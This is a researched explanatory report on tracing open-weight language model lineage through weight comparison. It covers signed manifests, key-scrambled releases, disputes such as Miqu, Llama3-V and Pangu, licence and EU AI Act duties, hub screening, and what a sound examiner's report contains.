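A developer can publish a release manifest, which lists the files in a release with a cryptographic hash of each, and sign it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that a downloaded file is exactly what the developer released. This protects users from the impostors Wood and Stringer mention, who upload malicious models under a trusted organisation's name.

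A manifest cannot identify an undeclared derivative, because the derivative's hashes will differ from those in the manifest. Someone who has copied a model can also sign a manifest for the copy as easily as the original developer can. The signature proves who signed the file but not how they obtained the weights.

Signed records are still useful for tracing if they have a reliable date. They establish which weights belong to the reference model and that those weights existed by that date. A developer can also publish a hash of the secret questions and answers before release, then reveal the questions and answers later. This prevents the developer from inventing marks after seeing how a suspect model behaves.

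### Releases scrambled on purpose

Some developers already scramble models to prevent merging. In *Secret Coordinates*, a 2026 MIT student report, Choi proposes scrambling open-weight releases to make them harder to edit. The developer keeps the transformation as a secret key. Anyone can run the model, but only someone with the key can easily make edits designed for the original coordinates.

Choi's main theorem concerns a model with two matrices and no activation function between them, which computes $BAx$. The developer releases $RA$ and $BR^\top$, where $R$ is a random rotation of the $d$ hidden coordinates. Suppose a useful edit strengthens some of the original coordinates and weakens others. In the original model this edit is a diagonal matrix $D$, with one number for each coordinate. In the released model it becomes $RDR^\top$, which mixes all the coordinates. If the entries of $D$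 sum to zero, the expected share of the edit's squared size that remains on the diagonal is

$$\frac{2}{d+2}$$

For 4,096 coordinates, this is about 0.05%. Someone who can only strengthen or weaken the released coordinates individually therefore cannot reproduce the edit. The sum must be zero because the rotation does not hide a change that scales every coordinate equally.

The protection is narrow. A rotation does not change the rank of an edit, so someone without the key can still train a low-rank adapter $UV^\top$ on the released model. Choi writes that secret coordinates "break locality, not rank". They don't prevent full fine-tuning either.

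The theorem also applies to only part of a real transformer. A developer can reorder an MLP's hidden units without changing the model's behaviour, but can't rotate them, and a diagonal edit stays diagonal under any reordering. Rotations can hide such edits only in the residual stream and inside the attention heads.

The key also does not stay secret if a close relative of the model is public. Choi lists aligning the model with a public reference model as an attack. For permutations, *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) proves that this alignment recovers the arrangement exactly if fine-tuning changed the weights by less than half the smallest change that any wrong reordering would cause.

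Scrambling a model's weights with a key before release would not prevent an examiner from comparing a derivative directly with the released file, because anyone who fine-tunes that file starts from its scrambled coordinates. Connecting separate releases is harder. If a developer uses different keys for the base and chat versions of a model, their weights will look unrelated, and the examiner will have to use invariants or alignment to connect them.

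Using a different key for each release could also show which release someone copied. A derivative that matches the chat version's coordinates probably came from the chat version, even if the base version behaves similarly. This works as a watermark, and rearranging the weights again would erase it too.

Having a key would not prove who made the model first. If the developer turns file X into file Y with a rotation $R$, anyone with both files can find $R$ by alignment and turn Y back into X with $R^\top$. A copier could therefore present the scrambled file Y as the original and $R^\top$ as the secret key. To guard against this, the developer needs a hash of the unscrambled weights dated before the release.

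## Using a match in disputes, licence enforcement and regulation

Weight comparison has seldom decided a dispute by itself. In most well-known cases, outsiders noticed something simpler, such as an unusual skill or a leftover name, and the developer then admitted where the model came from.

### How the known disputes ended

The strongest statistical evidence concerns Miqu-70B, the Mistral model that leaked in January 2024. Zhu and colleagues found that its weights are not independent of those of Llama 2-70B. Their order test checks whether hidden units are in their original positions, so the match also suggests that nobody had shuffled them. But Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had already disclosed the connection, writing in the post that Xu and colleagues cite as confirmation of the leak that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2. The test could not determine which model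 came from the other, so the direction of descent is known from his statement. He also called the leaked copy watermarked, but did not say whether the watermark had helped to identify the source.

The key evidence in the Llama3-V dispute of June 2024 was the model's behaviour. According to Zhang and Goldstein, the accusers asked it to read rare oracle bone inscriptions and give the modern Chinese characters. Llama3-V shared this unusual skill with MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which made the skill an unplanned watermark, and Llama3-V's developers soon acknowledged the copying. Zhang and Goldstein warn that such evidence depends heavily on the questions asked, because models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts.

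In September 2024, comparing weights helped to settle a dispute over Reflection-70B. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that its developer marketed the model as a breakthrough fine-tune, until members of the public compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up.

In March 2026 the software company Cursor released a coding model, Composer 2, without naming its base model. Outsiders could not download Composer 2, but a user found an identifier in the service's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor then acknowledged that it had started from Kimi. Moonshot said that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial arrangement, so the undisclosed base was not evidence of a broken licence.

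Nobody has shown that a developer scrambled the weights in any of these cases. Zhang and Goldstein call changes inside the attention heads extremely rare in practice and found none in the models of LeafBench. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a benchmark contains only models whose history is known and would leave out any that a developer had scrambled without being noticed.

### The Pangu dispute and the weight-spread fingerprint

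Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of upcycling it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), relies on a simple fingerprint, the spread of the attention weights.

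For each layer $\ell$, the method computes the standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$ of all the numbers in $W_Q$. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, which gives a curve of 48 values. The method draws the same kind of curve for $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and then correlates each curve with the other model's:

$$\rho=\operatorname{corr}\big((\sigma^A_1,\dots,\sigma^A_L),\,(\sigma^B_1,\dots,\sigma^B_L)\big)$$

If the models differ in depth, the method stretches the shorter curve by interpolation. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models in the paper had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

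Reordering the weights does not affect the weight-spread fingerprint, and the curves of known derivatives stay close to their parents'. One of these derivatives is Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from a smaller model, the method HonestAGI says Huawei used. On LeafBench, Zhang and Goldstein measured 99.6% accuracy for the fingerprint, compared with 99.2% for HuRef.

A correlation between two models' layer-by-layer weight spreads is weak as the main evidence for an accusation. The method reduces each $W_Q$ in Qwen2.5-14B, a matrix of 26 million numbers, to a single value, its spread. These values form a fairly smooth curve across the layers, and two smooth curves can easily correlate. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9, 16 have a correlation of 0.98, although they agree only in their first value. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar spreads, so 48 layers provide much less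 evidence than 48 independent measurements.

The paper's own background figures are a further problem. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and the accused pair, Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, scored only 0.027 above the top of that range. Many of the Qwen models differ in size and presumably started from separate random weights, so some independent pairs may score almost as high as the accused pair.

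Zeng and colleagues later also warned that statistics of this kind may produce false positives. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found that weight-spread scores for models from different developers overlapped substantially with scores for different-sized models from the same series. They put the boundary between the groups at about 0.92, but they rescaled their scores to run from 0 to 1, so this number is not directly comparable with HonestAGI's 0.927.

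Chen and colleagues propose a replacement called Trace, which is nearly the same measurement. For each matrix, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the weights average about zero, this is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant that depends only on the matrix's size, and a correlation ignores constants. The main difference is that Trace also uses the three MLP matrices. It separates models of one series from models by different developers better than the original does. This is a reason for caution when tracing descent, because it means the statistic responds to a shared recipe as well as to shared weights. AWM, the method of Zeng and colleagues, gives both groups low scores, which is correct if descent means inherited weights, though Chen and colleagues count it as a failure.

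A copier could also defeat the fingerprint with one scaling factor per layer. Multiplying $W_V$ by 10 and dividing $W_O$ by 10 leaves a layer's output unchanged but makes the spread of $W_V$ ten times as large and that of $W_O$ a tenth as large. By using a different factor in each layer, the copier could give these two curves almost any shape. Yoon and colleagues describe their method as robust to linear projection, but their normalisation removes only a factor that all layers share.

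The accusers' post also cited a line left in Huawei's published code files, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was not based on incremental training of another manufacturer's model (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The lab also said that it had followed common open-source practice and had properly licensed and marked all open-source components (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The copyright line is consistent with the lab's denial, because it shows where someone got the program that runs a model, and a developer can run newly trained weights with borrowed code.

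The accusation remains unproven. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though archived copies exist, and Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. But the calculation is easy to repeat, because Huawei and Alibaba both published their weights. The dispute lacked an examiner whom both sides accepted and a test that compares individual weights. Zhang and Goldstein listed Pangu as being of unclear origin in a comparison of 25 models, but they drew no conclusion about it in their text.

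A direct test might still be inconclusive. Yoon and colleagues say that Huawei reported training on 13 trillion tokens (their conclusion says 15 trillion). The longest continued pretraining in AWM's benchmark used 5.5 trillion tokens. A clear match between individual weights after so much training would be strong evidence against Huawei, but a failure to match would not clear it.

### Duties that follow a derivative

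Whether an undisclosed base model matters legally depends first on its licence. The Llama 3.1 Community License (Meta, 2024) and Google's Gemma Terms of Use, which cover Gemma 3, are contracts with their own rules for derivatives. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B under its own Qwen License and Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition.

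| Licence | Notices and naming | Limits on use | Size threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Copy of the licence, notice file, "Built with Llama" on display, and a model name that begins with "Llama" | Meta's acceptable use policy | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users |
| Gemma | Copy of the terms, notice file, and notices in changed files | Google's prohibited use policy, which distributors must pass on as a binding term | None |
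| Qwen | Copy of the licence, notices, and "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation | No separate use policy | Separate licence for commercial products above 100 million monthly users |
| Apache 2.0 | Copy of the licence, existing notices, and notices in changed files | None | None |
| Kimi K2 | Copyright and permission notice | None | "Kimi K2" on the user interface above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |

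Meta counts a company's users in the month before the model's release, so a company that grows later does not need a separate licence, but Moonshot's condition applies whenever a product passes the limit. Cursor announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue was more than $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, which is well above Moonshot's limit. Critics of Composer 2 therefore asked why its interface did not name Kimi, until Moonshot said it had authorised the use.

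Some licences also treat a model as a derivative even if it inherits no weights. The Gemma terms include models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma. Meta's naming rule likewise covers models trained or improved with Llama's outputs. A student model distilled from Llama 3.1 into fresh weights would therefore need a name beginning with "Llama", although no weight test could show that the rule applied.

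The examiner has to identify the exact release because the licence terms depend on it. Llama 2's licence has no naming rule, but it requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence and a notice, and it forbids using Llama 2's outputs to improve other large language models. Mistral therefore did not have to put "Llama" in Miqu's name, but it did have to give its customers a copy of Meta's licence. In the Pangu dispute, the alleged parent was an Alibaba model under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and lets developers choose any name. If Huawei had upcycled that model, it would have breached the licence only by omitting required notices. A false statement that Huawei had trained its model from scratch would be more serious, but it would be a matter of honesty in reporting rather than a breach of Alibaba's licence.

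### What a claimant must still show

A match proves that two models share weights to a degree that independent training would not produce. If an examiner found such a match between Llama 3.1-8B and a model that a company distributes under its own brand, Meta would still have several things to prove.

The claimant would have to show that the company's model came from Llama, not the other way round, and that the two do not share an older parent. Release dates usually settle this when the base model is famous. The claimant may need a test for the direction of descent when both models are little-known fine-tunes. Ogawa and colleagues likewise argue that similarity does not determine who holds the rights under a licence, because that depends on which model existed first.

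Meta would then have to show a breach. Its naming and notice rules apply when someone distributes a derivative or makes it available, so they would not apply to purely internal use. The company might also have a separate agreement, as Cursor did. An examiner should not describe a match as unauthorised use, because the weights cannot show whether such an agreement exists.

The hardest part of enforcing a licence may be establishing a legal right in the weights. Copyright normally protects what a person has created, but a training program computes weights automatically, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers them. A contract can bind the parties without copyright, but only if they accepted it. Someone who downloads a re-uploaded copy of Llama with an MIT label may never have seen Meta's terms. The uncertainty about copyright matters even more for Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which mainly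 permit what copyright would otherwise forbid. If copyright does not cover the weights, a copier may not need that permission.

Contracts between the parties can be easier to enforce. Ogawa and colleagues describe a customer who pays a company to fine-tune a particular base model and receives only access to a service. The contract can name the base model and give the customer a right to inspect the weights. A failed match would then be evidence that the supplier had used a different base model.

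### Obtaining the weights of a service

If a company offers the suspect model only as a service, the examiner has to get the weights from the company or make it run the test. This is simplest when the company consents. A developer who wants to answer an accusation can let a neutral examiner inspect the file on the developer's own machines, under an agreement that the examiner takes away only the results. The tests don't require the examiner to keep a copy of the weights, and many take minutes.

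Without consent, the claimant needs either a court order or a contract that allows an audit. Courts in some countries can order a party to disclose relevant files during a lawsuit and can allow only named experts to see them. The claimant normally has to give a reason first, which can be a strong match in outputs or a leftover identifier like the one in Cursor's service.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance. The Commission can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, so a developer might dispute a request for them.

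An examiner who receives a file also has to check that it contains the model customers use, because a dishonest company could hand over a different one. One way is to give the service and the model in the file the same questions with fixed answers, and compare the probabilities each assigns to every token of the answers. As Ogawa and colleagues note, these probabilities do not depend on the random choices a model makes when it writes text. They should match apart from rounding, or differ somewhat more if the service runs a quantized copy. The examiner should send the questions from ordinary customer accounts, so that the company cannot recognise them and route them to another model. If the service returns only text, the comparison needs many more questions and its result is less certain.

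The company should keep the model file unchanged from the date of the complaint, because it may replace the model before anyone inspects it. If it gives the court or the examiner a hash of the file at the start, they can detect a later substitution.

### Tracing harm and inherited flaws

A match can help investigators when a derivative causes harm and its uploader has not named its base. Once they know the base, they can find out which safeguards its developer built in, ask that developer for help, and look for other models with the same problem. The match does not prove that the base caused the harm, because whoever fine-tuned it may have removed its safeguards on purpose.

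To check whether a model inherited a flaw, an examiner can try the same harmful prompt on the base and several of its other descendants. If they all respond in the same way, the flaw probably came from the base. If only the model under examination has the flaw, someone probably introduced it later. The evidence is less clear for a merge, which may have inherited the flaw from any of its parents.

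An examiner who knows a model's parent knows which attacks to try first and which weights to use for comparison. Ogawa and colleagues cite two findings that support this. Adversarial prompts, which are inputs optimised to make a model misbehave, work better against a fine-tuned model if they were optimised on its base model rather than on an unrelated one. One method of detecting backdoors, which are hidden responses to a secret trigger, works less well without the base model's weights.

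The direction of descent also matters when warning developers about a flaw. A flaw in a base model can affect all its descendants, but one introduced by fine-tuning can affect only the fine-tuned model and its descendants. An examiner who mistakes a derivative for its base would therefore warn the wrong developers.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that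 uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The modifier's duties cover only the modification.

Qwen2.5-Coder shows how much training it takes to reach the one-third threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18 trillion tokens, then on 5.5 trillion more to make the coding model. Because the architecture stayed the same, the additional training used about 31% as much computation as the original. If another company had done the same work, it would have stayed just below the threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Cursor said that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into its Kimi base, so the rest would be about three times the base's share, far above the threshold.

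If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model's training took, the threshold becomes a third of $10^{23}$ operations for most models and a third of $10^{25}$ for models with systemic risk. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, someone modifying a 7.6-billion-parameter model would pass the lower threshold after about 730 billion tokens, compared with 6 trillion tokens for a third of Qwen2.5-7B's training.

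Comparing weights can reveal that a developer's documentation leaves out a base model, but the regulator needs training logs or records of hardware use to determine whether the modification passed the computation threshold. The distance between two sets of weights is not enough to establish this, because it depends on the learning rate and the data as well as on the amount of computation.

A hidden base can also affect which exemptions apply. Providers of models under free and open-source licences are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence is not open-source if it restricts use above a certain number of users, as Llama's does at 700 million. A developer who fine-tuned Llama and published the result under an MIT label could therefore claim an exemption the model did not qualify for.

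### Accusations of distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Comparing weights cannot settle this accusation, because a distilled student can be trained without copying any of its teacher's weights. The developers of the leading American models also keep their weights private, so an outside examiner has no reference model to compare against.

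The relevant evidence is in usage records. An American developer could look for groups of accounts that sent many systematic queries, and for payment or network details that connect those accounts to one company. To show that a particular model was trained on the answers, investigators would also need the training data or testimony from people who had worked on the model. Similar outputs alone would be weak evidence, because training data from the public internet already contains a lot of text written by American models.

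### Whether hubs should screen every upload

Screening is now fast enough to be practical for Hugging Face and other model hubs. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA takes about two minutes per model on an ordinary processor. At that rate, 100 machines could screen the 2.9 million public models on the Hub in about 40 days. The Hub's public records include about 1.15 million models dated from 2025, or about 3,100 a day, and five machines could have screened these as they arrived.

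Screening would help most with models whose origins are poorly recorded. Jewitt and colleagues found that about 70% of the models on the Hub in August 2025, or 1.35 million, named no parent. Users of these models cannot tell from the record which licence terms or known flaws might apply. Screening could suggest a parent for many of these models, which would save work for most uploaders, who have no reason to hide anything.

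The danger is a false accusation, which Bin Adil and Aamir consider the worst error a lineage tool can make. They accept missed derivatives to avoid it. Their tool made no false matches in 107 unrelated pairs, but that is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.8% per comparison. At that rate, comparing those 1.35 million untagged models with a single reference could produce about 37,000 false matches. Zhang and colleagues, who developed AttnDiff, warn that wrong attributions could lead to unwarranted legal claims against legitimate open-source developers and discourage collaboration. They call for human review alongside the technical test.

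A tool can also identify the right parent but describe the relationship unfairly. In Bin Adil and Aamir's benchmark, modelDNA classed Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tune of Llama 2-7B, as a quantized copy. The fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that their cosine similarity to the original was 0.9998, and the two files used different number formats. On a public page, this label would suggest that the developers had contributed nothing.

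A match can also expose developers who publish anonymously. Some people have good reasons to use pseudonyms, such as an employer who disapproves or a government they fear. A fingerprint can connect an anonymous upload to an earlier model that the same person published under their own name, even though the fingerprint itself contains no name. If the upload matches a private model, the match may reveal where the person works. But anonymity can also protect leakers, as the anonymous upload of Miqu shows.

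Screening is easiest to justify when its purpose is to complete the record of a model's origin. A hub could privately suggest a parent to the uploader, allow time for a correction or an explanation, and only then show a label such as "possible parent". It should not remove a model or alert a rights holder because of an automatic match alone. modelDNA already takes part of this approach. It reports an inconsistency only if the weights contradict an explicit claim about a model's origin, never because the uploader left the field empty. A hub should also avoid certifying models as original, because someone who has scrambled a copy could pass the screening and then display the certificate.

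Hubs do not fully control whether models are screened, however, because Bin Adil and Aamir have put their scanner online, where anyone can enter the name of a public model and get a verdict. A hub that declines to screen may still face accusations based on someone else's results and have no procedure for checking them.

### What a sound report contains

An examiner's report has to be useful to a reader who did not choose the examiner and may want to prove the result wrong. HonestAGI's paper risks losing that reader's trust by moving from a correlation to claims of "potential fabrication in technical reporting", and by adding that the model's main contributors were probably aware of their misconduct. A statistic about weights cannot be used to establish what anyone knew. Zhang and Goldstein write that their method can provide evidence of copying but is not designed to accuse anyone directly.

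A report that could withstand challenge would include the following:

- The exact files, with their hashes, sources and download dates, and the licence that accompanied the reference model on that date. For a service, the report should explain how the examiner confirmed that the inspected file was the one in use.
- The question the examiner set out to answer, such as whether the models are independent or which one came first, with separate evidence for each.
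- The method, the software version and every setting. If the method uses prompts or a sample of tokens, the examiner should have fixed them before seeing the results, since Zhang and colleagues showed with SELF that an accuser can manufacture a match by choosing the inputs.
- The steps taken to undo possible scrambling, including gain folding and any estimated permutation or rotation.
- All the comparisons the examiner made, including those that found nothing, and the error rate after allowing for their number.
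- Scores for models known to be unrelated, among them models of similar size and design, and different models from the suspect's and the reference's own series. This background would have exposed the weakness of the 0.927 in the Pangu dispute at once.
- Results for each layer or matrix as well as the overall score.
- Other explanations that the examiner considered, such as a common parent, an authorised copy, a mislabelled file or, for evidence from outputs, distillation.
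- The developer's response, and enough code and data for a second examiner to repeat the work.

The wording of the conclusion should match the strength of the evidence. modelDNA always reports that the weights "are statistically consistent with derivation from" a named model. That wording suits an automatic scan, but it can understate a strong result, because weak evidence is also consistent with derivation. If a valid test gives a p-value of $10^{-100}$ and a second examiner has confirmed the files, the examiner can state that the models are not independent. If the only evidence is a similar pattern of weight spreads, the examiner should state that the similarity justifies a closer comparison.
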